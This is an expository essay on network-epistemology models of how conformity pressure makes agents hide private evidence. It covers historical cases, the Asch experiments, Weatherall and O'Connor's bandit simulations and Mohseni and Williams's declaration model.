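# Conformity pressure in network models of belief, and the hiding of private evidence

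## What do these models take conformity and private evidence to be?

Network epistemology studies how the pattern of contacts among people affects what they come to believe. Researchers from economics, philosophy, psychology and related fields simulate small communities whose members gather evidence, hear from some of the others and revise their opinions, to see whether the community arrives at the truth. In the simplest models the members want only to be right, but in others they also want to fit in, so they may withhold information the others could have learned from. The modellers mostly had scientists and doctors in mind, but the wish to fit in could affect any group whose members exchange opinions, including people who publicly estimate the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.

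In the early 1700s Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, an English aristocrat, saw people in Turkey protect themselves against smallpox by variolation. They put pus from an infection into a small scratch, which usually brought on a mild illness and left the patient immune. She had her young son variolated under the supervision of her physician, Charles Maitland. Back in England she urged the practice on other physicians, who distrusted a treatment that a woman had learned from women in a non-Christian country. Maitland knew that it worked but hesitated to perform it where his English colleagues could see him. The resistance gave way only after 1722, when Princess Caroline, wife of the future George II, had her two daughters variolated and the nobility copied her.

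Weatherall and O'Connor, in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, pair this story with that of Ignaz Semmelweis, who started work at a maternity clinic of the Vienna General Hospital in 1846. Childbed fever was killing about 10 per cent of the clinic's patients, against 3–4 per cent in the clinic next door, which trained midwives instead of student doctors. In March 1847 a colleague cut himself during an autopsy and died of something very like childbed fever. Semmelweis guessed that the students were carrying "cadaverous particles" from corpses to patients. He made them wash their hands, and the death rate plummeted. Other physicians took offence at the idea that their hands were unclean, could not fit the particles into their theories of disease, and did not change their practice.

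A belief is what a person thinks is true, an action is what she does, such as washing her hands or not, and a declaration is what she tells others she thinks. After Maitland returned to England, his actions did not match his belief. Such a mismatch affects other people because a treatment yields evidence only when somebody uses it. Behavioral Scientist's *How Misinformation Can Spread Among Scientists*, an extract from a book by O'Connor and Weatherall, explains that each doctor who declined to try hand washing deprived his colleagues of evidence about it. A false declaration does a different sort of harm, because it misleads listeners or leaves them unable to tell how far to trust it.

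Maitland is a much better example than Semmelweis's critics of someone acting against his own beliefs. He had supervised a variolation himself and, as O'Connor and Weatherall (2019) point out in *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science*, had no qualms about it in Turkey. Nobody knows whether Semmelweis's critics acted against their beliefs. Some of them may have privately thought that hand washing worked and feared censure. But Weatherall and O'Connor concede that the critics may instead have held such strong opinions about disease that his figures could not change their minds, or may have thought him a quack and discounted his data. In either of these cases, a doctor who didn't wash his hands was acting on his beliefs.

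### Why people follow one another

People may do what those around them do for two different reasons. One is that the others may know something. If all of a doctor's colleagues prescribe a different drug from hers, it is sensible for her to wonder what they have seen. Psychologists call this informational influence, and it tends to change what a person privately thinks. The other reason is that dissent may bring penalties such as ridicule or ostracism. Psychologists call this normative influence. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) describes a person under normative influence as accepting the majority's view in public and keeping her own in private. From here on, "conformity pressure" refers only to the normative kind, meaning a reward for acting or speaking as the people around one do, or a penalty for not doing so, apart from what the evidence supports.

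An observer can't easily tell the two apart, and the most famous experiments on the subject mix them. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, sat one unsuspecting student among six to eight others he had coached, and asked each in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people judging without pressure erred less than 1 per cent of the time. On 12 of the 18 trials, the coached group all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 subjects went along with it in 36.8 per cent of their answers on those trials. About a quarter of them never did, and a few did nearly every time.

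The error rate rose from 3.6 per cent with one opponent to 13.6 per cent with two and 31.8 per cent with three, but extra opponents after that added little. A single truthful ally cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. Even a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority reduced errors to 9 per cent.

Asch counted declarations. His only evidence about beliefs came from the interviews afterwards, in which he heard both reasons for following the majority. Some of those who yielded had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right". Others had not wanted to spoil his results, or took their disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves that they had to hide. Some students did the reverse of Maitland's case: they came to believe that the majority was right but kept giving their own answer, because they felt obliged to report what they saw.

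The rate varies with time and place. Bond and Smith pooled 133 line-task studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people are readier to put the group's goals before their own. They also mention a Japanese experiment in which subjects conformed much more among friends than among strangers. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, put the average error rate in the strict replications that Bond and Smith collected at 25 per cent. Their own replication, with subjects recruited on a Swiss campus, found a rate of 33 per cent. Asch's result has therefore held up reasonably well, though his figure of 36.8 per cent can't be assumed to hold in other settings.

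Subjects in line-judging experiments have nothing to gain from answering correctly. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, found that the effect of rewarding accuracy on conformity depends on how hard the task is. Their 90 participants did eyewitness tasks, such as picking a man out of a line-up, alongside two confederates who agreed on wrong answers. Some participants could win $20 by scoring in the top 12 per cent. On easy tasks this incentive cut conformity by about half, to an error rate of 15 per cent, but on hard tasks it increased conformity.

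Weatherall and O'Connor presume that the uncertain participants were relying on their peers to get the answer right, which seems the natural reading. Paying people for correct answers can outweigh their wish to fit in, but it also gives those who cannot tell the answer more reason to copy others who may know it. The experiment was small, and Franzen and Mader call the wider evidence on incentives inconclusive. When they paid one Swiss franc for each line judged correctly, errors fell from 33 to 25 per cent, so much of the conformity remained, though the payment was modest.

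### The basic model

Most of this literature builds on a model in which nobody wishes to fit in. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published it in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman brought it into the philosophy of science in 2007. The model places people in a network, where two people are neighbours if they share a link, and links run both ways.

Each member of the network, or agent, repeatedly faces the same choice between two options. Modellers call this a bandit problem and call the options arms, after slot machines, which were once known as one-armed bandits. In Weatherall and O'Connor's version, arm A pays out with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.5 + ε, where ε is a small positive number. For Semmelweis's colleagues, arm B would be hand washing, and a payout would be a patient who lives. The agents do not know these probabilities, and they learn about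 an arm only when somebody pulls it.

An agent instead has credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Because she is unsure of each arm's rate, the model represents her credences about it as a beta distribution, a curve over all possible rates from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine the curve's shape. One can think of α as the number of successes she has seen from the arm and β as the number of failures. Her expected rate for the arm is α/(α + β). Weatherall and O'Connor draw the starting values of α and β at random between 0 and 4, which amounts to very little experience.

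In each round, every agent pulls the arm with the higher expected rate a fixed number of times. She then sees her own results and those of her neighbours. For each arm, she adds the successes to α and the failures to β. If the other arm now looks better, she switches to it in the next round.

An agent who has α = 2 and β = 2 for arm B expects it to succeed half the time. If she pulls it five times and gets three successes, her α becomes 2 + 3 = 5 and her β becomes 2 + 2 = 4, so her expected rate rises to 5/9, about 0.56. Suppose a neighbour also pulled B five times and got one success. Those pulls count exactly as much as her own, so her α becomes 5 + 1 = 6 and her β becomes 4 + 4 = 8, and her expected rate drops to 6/14, about 0.43. If she expects arm A to succeed half the time, she stops pulling B.

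No agent in this example has reasoned badly, since even if B's true rate is 0.55, five pulls will give one success or none about 13 per cent of the time. An agent with a stronger prior would have changed her estimate less. If she starts from α = 20 and β = 20, she also expects a rate of one half, but three successes in five pulls raise her estimate only to 23/45, about 0.51. In the model, a strong prior represents an entrenched opinion of the kind that may have defeated Semmelweis.

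Private evidence is what a person has observed or worked out and others cannot see unless she acts on it or reports it. In the basic model, an agent's neighbours see the result of every pull she makes, and nobody misreports. Only her credence and what she has heard from her other neighbours stay private, because she shares her own results but does not pass on theirs. Agents also do not try to infer what a neighbour knows from the arm she chooses.

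This does little harm so long as everyone acts on her beliefs. Evidence that persuades an agent leads her to pull the arm, and her pulls produce new evidence that her neighbours do see. Weatherall and O'Connor add a payoff for matching one's neighbours, which can keep a persuaded agent from pulling the arm. In some other models, such as one by Aydin Mohseni and Cole Williams, agents share no data and hear only declarations, so everything an agent observes is private until she speaks.

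### Who hears from whom

A handful of network shapes recur throughout the literature. The link counts below are for ten agents.

| Network | Pattern of links | Number of links |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Everyone has a link to everyone else | 45 |
| Cycle | A ring, in which each agent has two neighbours | 10 |
| Wheel | A ring of nine, plus a hub with a link to each of them | 18 |
| Star | A hub with a link to each of the other nine, who have no links among themselves | 9 |
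| Two cliques | Two complete groups of five, with a single link between the groups | 21 |

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each of several group sizes. The cycle settled on the better arm most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network, even though members of the complete network see the most evidence. The complete network was much faster than the other two, however. Zollman found the same trade-off between speed and reliability when he examined every possible network of three to six agents.

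His worked example shows why. It uses a simpler version of the model, in which doctors already understand the old treatment, so further work on it reveals nothing about the new one. Four researchers give the new treatment a 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 chance of being better than the old one. Only the last two think it more likely than not to be better, so only they try it. It is in fact better, but both experiments happen to come out mildly against it, each with a result that has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four researchers hear both results, and their credences fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Since all four are now below one half, nobody tries the new treatment again, and no further evidence can arrive to correct the error.

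Bad luck of this kind has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If the most confident researcher had known only her own result, her confidence would have been 0.56 and she would have run another trial. O'Connor and Weatherall think something similar arguably happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, and most researchers dropped the correct theory, that bacteria cause ulcers, for about thirty years.

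The finding applies more narrowly than it first seemed to. Zollman had set the success rates of the two arms at 0.5 and 0.501, which makes them extremely hard to tell apart. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations over a much wider range of settings. Sparse networks had an advantage only where few researchers, small batches of data and a small gap between the arms made learning difficult. Elsewhere they only slowed learning. Zollman's own later survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, also says that keeping a variety of opinions alive helps with hard problems but takes longer.

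The agents in these simulations are not modeled as caring what others think of them, yet a complete network can still end up unanimous and wrong. So can an informational cascade, in which people reasonably set aside their own evidence because earlier choices seem to outweigh it. Agreement on a mistake is therefore not, by itself, a sign that anyone felt pressure to agree. A private conversation might reveal such pressure. A researcher misled by bad luck will defend the old treatment in private as readily as in public, whereas Maitland, asked in private about variolation, presumably would have said that it worked.

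## What happens when researchers want to act as their neighbours do?

In the basic model, every agent pulls the arm she thinks is better, so nobody can end up in Maitland's position. Weatherall and O'Connor make that position possible by changing only the rule for choosing an arm. An agent's payoff now combines the success she expects from the arm with a reward for doing as her neighbours do.

### The price of standing out

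Let a be the number of her neighbours who pulled arm A in the last round, and b the number who pulled arm B. Write E(A) and E(B) for the success rates she expects from the two arms, each of them α/(α + β) as before. Her expected payoff from arm A is then

u(A) = k(a − b) + E(A)

The conformity parameter k is what she gains for each neighbour she matches and loses for each neighbour she doesn't. It can be zero but never negative, so no agent enjoys being different for its own sake. For arm B, a and b change places:

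u(B) = k(b − a) + E(B)

She picks the arm with the larger total. She therefore gives up A for B only if k(b − a) + E(B) is greater than k(a − b) + E(A). With the social terms on one side and the expected rates on the other, the condition becomes

E(B) − E(A) > 2k(a − b)

The 2 appears because, when she leaves a majority, she loses the reward for matching those neighbours and also incurs the penalty for differing from them.

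Suppose a researcher expects arm A to succeed half the time and arm B to succeed 60 per cent of the time, and all four of her neighbours pull A. If k is 0.01, A is worth 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.54 to her and B is worth −0.04 + 0.6 = 0.56, so she switches to B and her neighbours see results from B. If k is 0.02, A is worth 0.58 and B only 0.52, so she stays with A. Her opinion of B is the same in both cases, but in the second she produces no evidence about B, and her neighbours see one more colleague pulling A.

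A single ally makes it much easier to go against the majority. If one of the four neighbours had pulled B in the last round, a − b would be 2 instead of 4, and the advantage she needs would fall from 0.16 to 0.08. She would then switch even at k = 0.02. Asch's subjects also conformed far less when they had one ally. If her neighbours split evenly, the social terms cancel and she acts on her belief, however large k is.

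Weatherall and O'Connor's conforming agents share every result they get. The main loss is evidence they never produce, which a rule requiring everyone to publish all their data wouldn't recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* sums up this line of work by saying that conforming agents are "often unwilling to pass on good information that goes against the grain", a description that needs some care when applied to these agents.

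Each agent assumes that her neighbours will repeat what they did in the last round, so if all her neighbours chose A while secretly favouring B, she treats them as she would treat convinced supporters of A.

In the formula, pressure grows in proportion to the number of opponents, so nine exert nine times as much pressure as one. Fazelpour and Steel object in *Diversity, Trust and Conformity* that pressure levels off once the majority reaches a certain size, according to the psychological literature. Asch's own figures support this, since they hardly rose after the third opponent. Weatherall and O'Connor tried a version in which the share of neighbours counts instead of the number, and found essentially the same results after rescaling k. The objection is fair as psychology, but it doesn't seem to affect the conclusions much.

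### Five ways to settle down

Without conformity pressure, a community ends in agreement, right or wrong, and everyone acts on what she believes. With conformity pressure, the community has five stable outcomes.

| Outcome | What agents do | What agents believe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus | All pull B | All think B better |
| Correct with disagreement | All pull B | Some think A better |
| Incorrect consensus | All pull A | All think A better |
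| Incorrect with disagreement | All pull A | Some think B better |
| Polarization | Some pull A, others pull B | Beliefs differ, and some who pull A may know that B is better |

An observer who saw only the agents' choices could not tell the first outcome from the second, or the third from the fourth. Maitland in England resembles a dissenter in the fourth. The dissenters never try the arm they prefer, so nothing happens to dislodge the group. (No outcome is perfectly permanent, because a freak run of results can always change somebody's mind.)

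Conformity can also make people who are wrong do the right thing. O'Connor and Weatherall think that variolation finally spread through the English nobility in much this way, with people copying the princess and evidence having relatively little influence.

A group can keep pulling the worse arm even when every member knows the other is better. Suppose five colleagues are all linked to one another and all pull A, and each also has one outside contact who pulls B. Each sees a steady supply of results from both arms, so her estimates approach the true rates, say 0.5 for A and 0.55 for B, and all five learn that B is better. But each has four neighbours pulling A and one pulling B, so she switches only if 0.05 is greater than 2k(4 − 1), or 6k. Any k above about 0.0083 keeps her on A. All five would be better off if they switched together, because each would then have the better arm and match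 all her neighbours, but none of them gains by switching first.

### The agent between two cliques

A milder version of this arrangement produces polarization. Suppose that in the two-clique network, one group of five has settled on A and the other on B. Four members of the A group have no neighbour who pulls B, so they get no new evidence about it. The fifth, who is linked to the B group, sees her neighbour's results there in every round and eventually learns that B is better.

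She is in the same position as each of the five colleagues above, with four neighbours on one side and one on the other. If k is above 0.0083, she keeps pulling A even though she has learned the truth. Because agents share only the results of their own pulls, her clique never sees the evidence she saw.

A real physician in her place could at least mention in conversation that the doctors across town lose fewer patients. The model doesn't allow this, because it contains no declarations. It therefore fits best where only nearby results persuade people, or where speaking up for a practice would carry about the same penalty as adopting it.

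Some networks cannot stay divided like this. In a cycle, an agent on the border between a stretch of A and a stretch of B has one neighbour who chooses A and one who chooses B, so the pressures on her cancel out. She also sees results for both A and B. Eventually she learns that B is better and switches. The border then moves by one place, and the stretch of A keeps shrinking until it is gone. In a complete network, everybody sees the same results and feels the same pressure, so a division cannot last there either. Weatherall and O'Connor never found a stable division in the wheel. Polarization requires cliques, which are groups with many links inside and few to the outside.

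O'Connor and Weatherall infer that more links across a community should reduce this kind of polarization, because information would flow more freely. If distrust were the cause, new links alone would not help. Their inference seems right but incomplete, because the five colleagues who all know better already have the information. They also need links to people who already take the better action, and many such links if the pressure to conform is strong. At k = 0.1, a majority of even one neighbour against the better action raises the advantage an agent needs to 0.2, four times the true gap of 0.05. The agent between the cliques would need four such outside contacts, as many as she has colleagues inside, before she acted on what she knew.

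### What the simulations found

The model is hard to solve algebraically because agents occupy such different positions in the network, so Weatherall and O'Connor simulated it. For their main comparison, they generated random networks of ten agents, with a 50% chance of a link between each pair, and kept only the connected networks. Arm A succeeded with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.55, and every agent pulled her chosen arm five times a round. They ran 10,016 simulations of 10,000 rounds each for every level of conformity, though most groups settled in far fewer than 1,000 rounds.

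With no conformity pressure, the members of every group came to share the same belief, and that belief was correct in 96 per cent of runs. With weak pressure (k = 0.0005), the whole group still took the better action in 96 per cent of runs. With stronger pressure (k = 0.1), the whole group took the better action in 55 per cent of runs and the worse action in 44 per cent, and the remaining 1 per cent of groups were polarized.

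Under the switching rule, those two values of k have different effects on an agent who has learned the true rates and so sees an advantage of 0.05 in B. At k = 0.0005, she needs an advantage of only 0.009 to pull B even when nine neighbours all pull A, so she pulls B. With the same neighbours, she would pull A once k exceeded about 0.003. At k = 0.1, a majority of one is enough to make her pull A. Early in a run, though, an agent at k = 0.1 may still go against her neighbours, because she has seen little data and her estimates of the two arms can differ widely.

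At k = 0.1, all ten agents acted alike in 99 per cent of runs, but they agreed in belief, rightly or wrongly, in only about 16 per cent. In roughly five runs out of six, a group that looked unanimous contained at least one agent who privately thought the other arm better. Unanimous behaviour in these groups was therefore very poor evidence of unanimous belief. This doesn't show that most agents were hiding something, because a run counts as divided in belief even if only one of the ten dissents.

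Weatherall and O'Connor explain why the success rate stops falling near one half by considering a group whose members care only about matching one another. Such a group would settle on whichever arm had more support at the start. Since the agents' starting beliefs are random, that would be the better arm about half the time. As k rises, the outcome depends less on learning and more on chance, so some of the groups in the 55 per cent reached the better arm by luck.

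They tested this explanation by adding arms. One arm succeeded 55 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. If strongly conformist groups choose at random, they should find the best of three arms about a third of the time, the best of four a quarter of the time and the best of five a fifth of the time. At k = 0.5 the groups found it in 34, 25 and 19 per cent of runs, very close to those predictions. Without conformity pressure, groups found the best of five arms more than 88 per cent of the time. These results suggest that the two-armed results make conformist groups look better than they should, because scientists often have more than two hypotheses to choose from.

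The outcome is a coin toss because the starting beliefs are random. If a community had collected good evidence before anyone felt pressure to agree, the early majority would be right more often, and following it would do less harm. Zollman has a model of majority-following that assumes such prior evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor think a random start suits their historical cases better, because a practice such as hand washing was new and some of the people judging it began as sceptics.

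### Who feels the pressure

The shape of the network matters little when pressure is weak. At k = 0.0005 the complete network did slightly worse than the others because, as Zollman found, a run of unlucky results reaches everyone at once. At k = 0.1 the differences were large, with the cycle settling on the better action in 87 per cent of runs and the wheel in 57 per cent.

Weatherall and O'Connor blame the wheel's hub. It has the most influence of any agent but also faces the most pressure to conform, so the agent best placed to spread a good practice is the least free to adopt it. The number of neighbours each agent has is a further reason. An agent in a cycle has two, and when they split evenly, she follows her own evidence. In a ten-agent wheel, the hub has nine neighbours and every other agent has three, so no agent's neighbours can split evenly. At k = 0.1, every agent in the wheel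 who has learned the true rates does what most of her neighbours do. In the cycle, two adjacent agents who both favour B can keep choosing it, because each has one neighbour who does the same.

Princess Caroline was about as central as anyone in England, and the new practice spread from her. She looks like a counterexample, but the model cannot represent her, because its links carry influence equally in both directions and other people's opinions put much less pressure on her than hers put on them. Weatherall and O'Connor leave for later work the question of whose mind or behaviour it would be most useful to change.

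In the two-clique network, polarization appeared in 25 to 50 per cent of runs once k was large enough. It was more common when the arms were hard to tell apart and when agents made few pulls in each round. If each clique chose an arm independently and at random, they would disagree 50 per cent of the time, and both would choose the better arm only 25 per cent of the time. Weatherall and O'Connor note that cliques settling independently can do worse than a single group choosing at random.

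Two perfect cliques with one link between them are an extreme case. Many real social networks are "small worlds", in which most links are local and a few reach far across the network. Weatherall and O'Connor built such networks with 50 agents. They started from a ring in which each agent was linked to her nearest neighbours, between 4 and 16 of them, and then moved a small fraction of the links at random. Polarization was common here too, especially where agents had fewer links. To check that the divided groups were not just slow to agree, they ran some of the simulations for 100,000 rounds, and the proportions did not change.

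In 2023 Weatherall and O'Connor issued a corrected version of the paper. It replaced the two charts that compare networks under weak and under strong pressure, in which Keith Dyck had noticed an error. The figures of 87 per cent for the cycle and 57 per cent for the wheel did not change.

### When being wrong is costly

Conformity does less harm when the better arm is much better. Weatherall and O'Connor varied arm B's success rate from 0.51 to 0.7 and found that groups chose better, and believed more accurately, as the gap widened. This is partly because a larger gap produces fewer misleading results, and partly because a bigger payoff advantage can outweigh the influence of more neighbours. Nine unanimous opponents can keep an informed agent from choosing B at a k of about 0.0006 if B's true rate is 0.51, but k must be about 0.011 if the rate is 0.7. O'Connor and Weatherall's extreme example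 is the belief that drinking cyanide is safe, which no amount of social pressure could sustain for long.

In the model, the agent who chooses an action benefits if it succeeds, but in real life the benefit often goes to someone else. Hand washing raised a patient's chance of survival from about 0.9 to 0.97, a larger difference than the one in the main simulations, but a doctor who refused to wash was in no danger himself. In contrast, smallpox was spreading through London when Princess Caroline had her daughters variolated, and the families deciding whether to variolate had their own children at risk. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that this difference helps explain why variolation overcame resistance and hand washing did not.

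They extend the point to modern cases. The damage from burning fossil fuels comes later, herd immunity protects people who refuse vaccines, and rejecting evolution does a person no day-to-day harm. On this account, conformity should be strongest on questions where a mistake does little harm to the person making it, even if the answer matters enormously to everyone else. The argument is plausible, but the simulations don't test it, because no agent in them is harmed by another's choice.

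### Getting unstuck

Weatherall and O'Connor also give every agent a small chance in each round of ignoring her neighbours and acting on her beliefs alone. An agent who secretly prefers B will then sometimes choose it, and her neighbours will see the results.

This frees a group in two ways. Evidence about B gradually reaches people who had none, and sometimes several members happen to try B in the same round, which weakens the pressure on everyone else in the next. In the earlier example at k = 0.02, the agent with four neighbours on A needed an advantage of 0.16 and saw only 0.1. If just one of those neighbours tries B for a single round, she needs only 0.08, so she switches, which makes it easier for others to switch. Chance trials can also move a group off the better arm, but less often, because agents with good beliefs tend to draw the group back to it.

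A little experimentation hardly changes the earlier results. Private disagreement persists, and cliques still polarize. As experimentation becomes more frequent, these outcomes become rarer and groups are more likely to reach accurate beliefs.

Occasional candour can rescue a group whose members hide what they know, but not one in which everyone wrongly thinks A is better. An experimenting agent does what she already believes in, so nobody in that group tries B. The group needs members who sometimes try the option they think is worse. In the lecture slides *Introduction to Network Epistemology*, Weatherall (2025) reports that this is enough in the basic model, where a community whose agents occasionally explore, or simply make mistakes, always reaches the true consensus in the end.

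Conformity usually worsens a group's choices. The main exception is in the complete network, where strong conformity combined with experimentation can improve them. Without conformity pressure, ten agents who see all of each other's data agree very quickly, sometimes on the wrong arm. Under pressure, some agents keep a minority belief but rarely act on it, testing it just often enough for the evidence to build up and persuade the rest.

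Conformity can also help a network adopt B sooner. Weatherall and O'Connor describe three agents in a line, of whom only the first favours B. Her results persuade the second to switch. The third might have needed many more results to be persuaded by the evidence alone, but the second agent's example can lead her to switch sooner. In the cycle, raising k could cut the time the whole network took to adopt B by a quarter or more, with very little effect on how often it adopted B.

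### How far the results reach

All of this assumes that the same links determine whose results an agent sees and whose actions she wants to match. Weatherall and O'Connor believe this is often realistic, but they point out that a scientist might read everybody's evidence and care only about the approval of a small group.

Fazelpour and Steel's simulations come close to that case. Each agent belongs to one of two social groups and wants to match only members of its own group, although in a complete network it sees everyone's results. The payoff is also different. It weighs an arm's expected success against the share of the agent's circle that chose the arm, and the presence of outsiders weakens the pressure to conform. Conformity again lowered the chance that a group of ten would settle on the better arm, whatever the mix of members. Mixed groups did better than uniform ones when the pressure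 was weak, and worse when it was strong. Agents who conformed only to their own group could also stay polarized in the complete network despite seeing all the evidence, whereas Weatherall and O'Connor's agents could not.

Fazelpour and Rubin, in *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*, scaled this up to 40 agents in two equal groups and varied how strongly people preferred links within their own group. The arms had almost identical success rates, 0.499 and 0.5, so even a very small weight on conformity mattered. When that weight was 0.004 and agents fully trusted each other's data, 90 per cent of communities settled on the better arm if links ignored group membership, 80 per cent if links within a group were twice as likely as links across groups, and 60 per cent if they were eight times as likely. At a weight of 0.012, the figures were 61, 51 and 38 per cent. The last is worse than a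 coin toss because the two groups so often settled on different arms. Without conformity pressure, the preference for one's own group did not appreciably change how often communities succeeded in the long run.

Weatherall and O'Connor make much stronger claims for some of their results than for others. The one they call robust is that conformity generally makes a community worse at finding and acting on the truth. Raising k had this effect in virtually every network and at virtually every setting they tried, and the two later studies found it again with a different payoff. But the studies share the same basic model, in which agents reason perfectly about bandit problems and report honestly. Their agreement is good evidence that the finding does not depend on one formula, and much weaker evidence about how scientists behave.

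Weatherall and O'Connor offer their other results, including stable polarization, only as "how-possibly" results. The wish to conform could divide a community in this way, but other evidence is needed to establish whether it has divided a real one. They warn that many of the particular patterns change with the model's settings, so percentages such as 55 and 87 describe ten simulated agents at one value of k and are not estimates for a real profession. In support of their robust result, they also cite Mohseni and Williams, who found similar harm among agents who hear each other's statements but never see each other's data.

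## What can listeners learn from opinions shaped by conformity?

In *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, Mohseni and Williams (2019) model people who shift their declarations towards what their neighbours say. To learn from these declarations, a listener has to judge how much each one reflects the speaker's belief and how much it reflects a wish to agree.

### When a speaker says what she believes

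Mohseni and Williams imagine Roman citizens discussing whether Caesar or Pompeia is better qualified for office. One answer is right, but nobody ever finds out which. On each turn, a randomly chosen citizen receives some private evidence, such as a piece of news. She combines it with what she has learned from everybody's past declarations, then declares for one candidate. The whole community hears her, but she feels pressure to agree only with her neighbours. The links in this network therefore carry only conformity pressure, whereas those in Weatherall and O'Connor's model also carry information.

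Let P(x) be the speaker's credence that a claim x is true, and N(x) the share of her neighbours who currently declare x. Her payoff from declaring x is

U(x) = αP(x) + (1 − α)N(x)

The truth-seeking weight α runs from 0 to 1 and differs from person to person. (It is unrelated to the α that counted successes in the bandit problem.) A person always says what she believes if her α is 1, and always sides with the majority of her neighbours if it is 0.

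There are only two things she can say, so her credence in the alternative is 1 − P and the share of neighbours who declare it is 1 − N. She declares x if

αP + (1 − α)N > α(1 − P) + (1 − α)(1 − N)

Collecting everything on the left gives

α(2P − 1) + (1 − α)(2N − 1) > 0

The first term is positive if she thinks x more likely than not, and the second is positive if most of her neighbours declare x.

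If all her neighbours say the opposite, N = 0 and the condition reduces to 2αP > 1, or α > 1/(2P). With a credence of 0.9, her α must exceed about 0.56 for her to state her own view. With a credence of 0.6, it must exceed about 0.83. If her α is one half or less, she never contradicts unanimous neighbours, however sure she is.

As in Asch's experiments, allies make it easier for her to say what she believes. If one of her four neighbours already declares x, the thresholds fall to about 0.38 and 0.71. If the neighbours are evenly split, the second term disappears, and she says what she believes at any α above zero.

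### What dissent and agreement reveal

Listeners in this model know the rule that speakers follow. They can see what a speaker's neighbours have declared, and they know how α varies across the community, but they don't know the speaker's own α or her evidence. They use Bayes' rule to work out what she probably believes.

In the simulations, a piece of evidence is a number σ between 0 and 1. Its probability density is 2σ if x is true and 2 − 2σ if x is false, so high numbers favour x. These formulas are convenient because someone who starts with a credence of one half and sees σ ends up with a credence of σ. If α is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and everyone starts with a credence of one half, listeners can draw the following inferences.

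| What the speaker's neighbours say | Chance she declares x if x is true | Chance she declares x if x is false | Listeners' credence in x once she declares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deny x | 25 per cent | 6 per cent | 0.81 |
| Evenly divided | 75 per cent | 25 per cent | 0.75 |
| All declare x | 94 per cent | 75 per cent | 0.56 |

A lone dissenter must care a lot about the truth and have strong evidence, or she would have kept quiet. Her declaration therefore changes listeners' beliefs more than anyone else's. Mohseni and Williams prove that, in general, a declaration in their model is more informative when a larger share of the speaker's neighbours are on the other side.

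A speaker with divided neighbours reveals which way she leans, but little about how strongly. Agreement with unanimous neighbours reveals very little, because it rules out only a speaker who is fairly truth-seeking and also firmly disbelieves x. (Mohseni and Williams's text describes the excluded speaker as one who strongly believes x, but their own inequality implies the reverse.)

Dissent is rare, however. If x is true and all of a speaker's neighbours deny it, the speaker denies it too three times in four, and each such denial lowers listeners' credence in x from 0.5 to 0.44. On average, the speaker's declaration raises credence in the truth only from 0.5 to about 0.54. If the neighbours are divided, the average rises to about 0.63. So a lone dissent is the most informative single declaration, but declarations are most informative on average when the speaker's neighbours disagree with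 one another. Mohseni and Williams did not prove the claim about averages, but checked it by computation for several distributions of evidence and of α.

How much weight listeners give dissent depends on who is in the community. In this model, nobody enjoys being contrary or says the same thing regardless of the evidence. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, analyse people who choose one after another, each seeing all the earlier choices. When everyone is rational, a single choice against a long run of agreement changes beliefs drastically. When the group includes a few people who always make the same choice whatever they know, observers attribute a very unlikely choice to one of them.

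### Why stars do badly and cycles do well

Mohseni and Williams simulated communities of 2 to 20 people on several kinds of network. Each community began unanimous for the truth, unanimous against it or evenly split, and its members all began with the same credence of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in the truth. They ran every combination of settings 10,000 times, with 100 turns per run.

The star network did worst every time, both in how much people believed the truth and in how often they declared it. The cycle, which Mohseni and Williams call the circle, did best on both counts. Complete networks, random networks and networks in which everyone had the same fairly large number of neighbours came in between. Without conformity pressure, the shape of the network would have made no difference, because everybody hears every declaration. In Zollman's model, by contrast, cycles did well because misleading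 results spread slowly through them.

The cycle has an advantage because people in it more often have divided neighbours. The next table applies the earlier assumptions to very large networks and shows listeners' average credence in the truth after one more declaration, if they start at 50 per cent. Without conformity pressure, every entry would be 62.5 per cent.

| Network | Community evenly split | Nine in ten declare the same thing |
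|---|---|---|
| Star | 53.6 per cent | 53.6 per cent |
| Cycle | 58.0 per cent | 55.2 per cent |
| Complete | 62.5 per cent | 54.1 per cent |

In a large star network, nearly everyone's only neighbour is the hub, so almost every speaker faces a single opinion, whatever the rest of the community thinks. In a complete network, everyone faces the same mix of opinion. This is ideal when the community is evenly split, because everyone can then speak freely, but when the community is close to consensus, everyone faces the same large majority.

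In the cycle, a few dissenters can relieve the people beside them of conformity pressure by leaving them with divided neighbours. If nine people in ten declare the same thing, the chance that a person's two neighbours disagree is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. This figure assumes that neighbours' declarations are independent, so it is likely to be too high, since people who copy their neighbours tend to form long stretches of agreement. If all the dissenters stood side by side, only the people near the two ends of their stretch would have divided neighbours. But such stretches could form in the simulations too, and the cycle still came first.

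Mohseni and Williams conjecture that a community under conformity pressure would communicate more honestly if it had fewer links, so long as it stayed connected, and if its central members had less influence. Their model understates the usual drawback of having fewer links, because its agents still hear people whose approval they no longer seek. Someone who loses touch with a colleague generally stops hearing that colleague's information as well.

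### Why the truth wins in the long run

Given unlimited time, every community in this model comes to believe and declare the truth, whatever its network. The proof tracks the public credence q, which is the credence in the truth of someone who has heard every declaration but has no evidence of her own. Let ℓ = (1 − q)/q be the odds against the truth.

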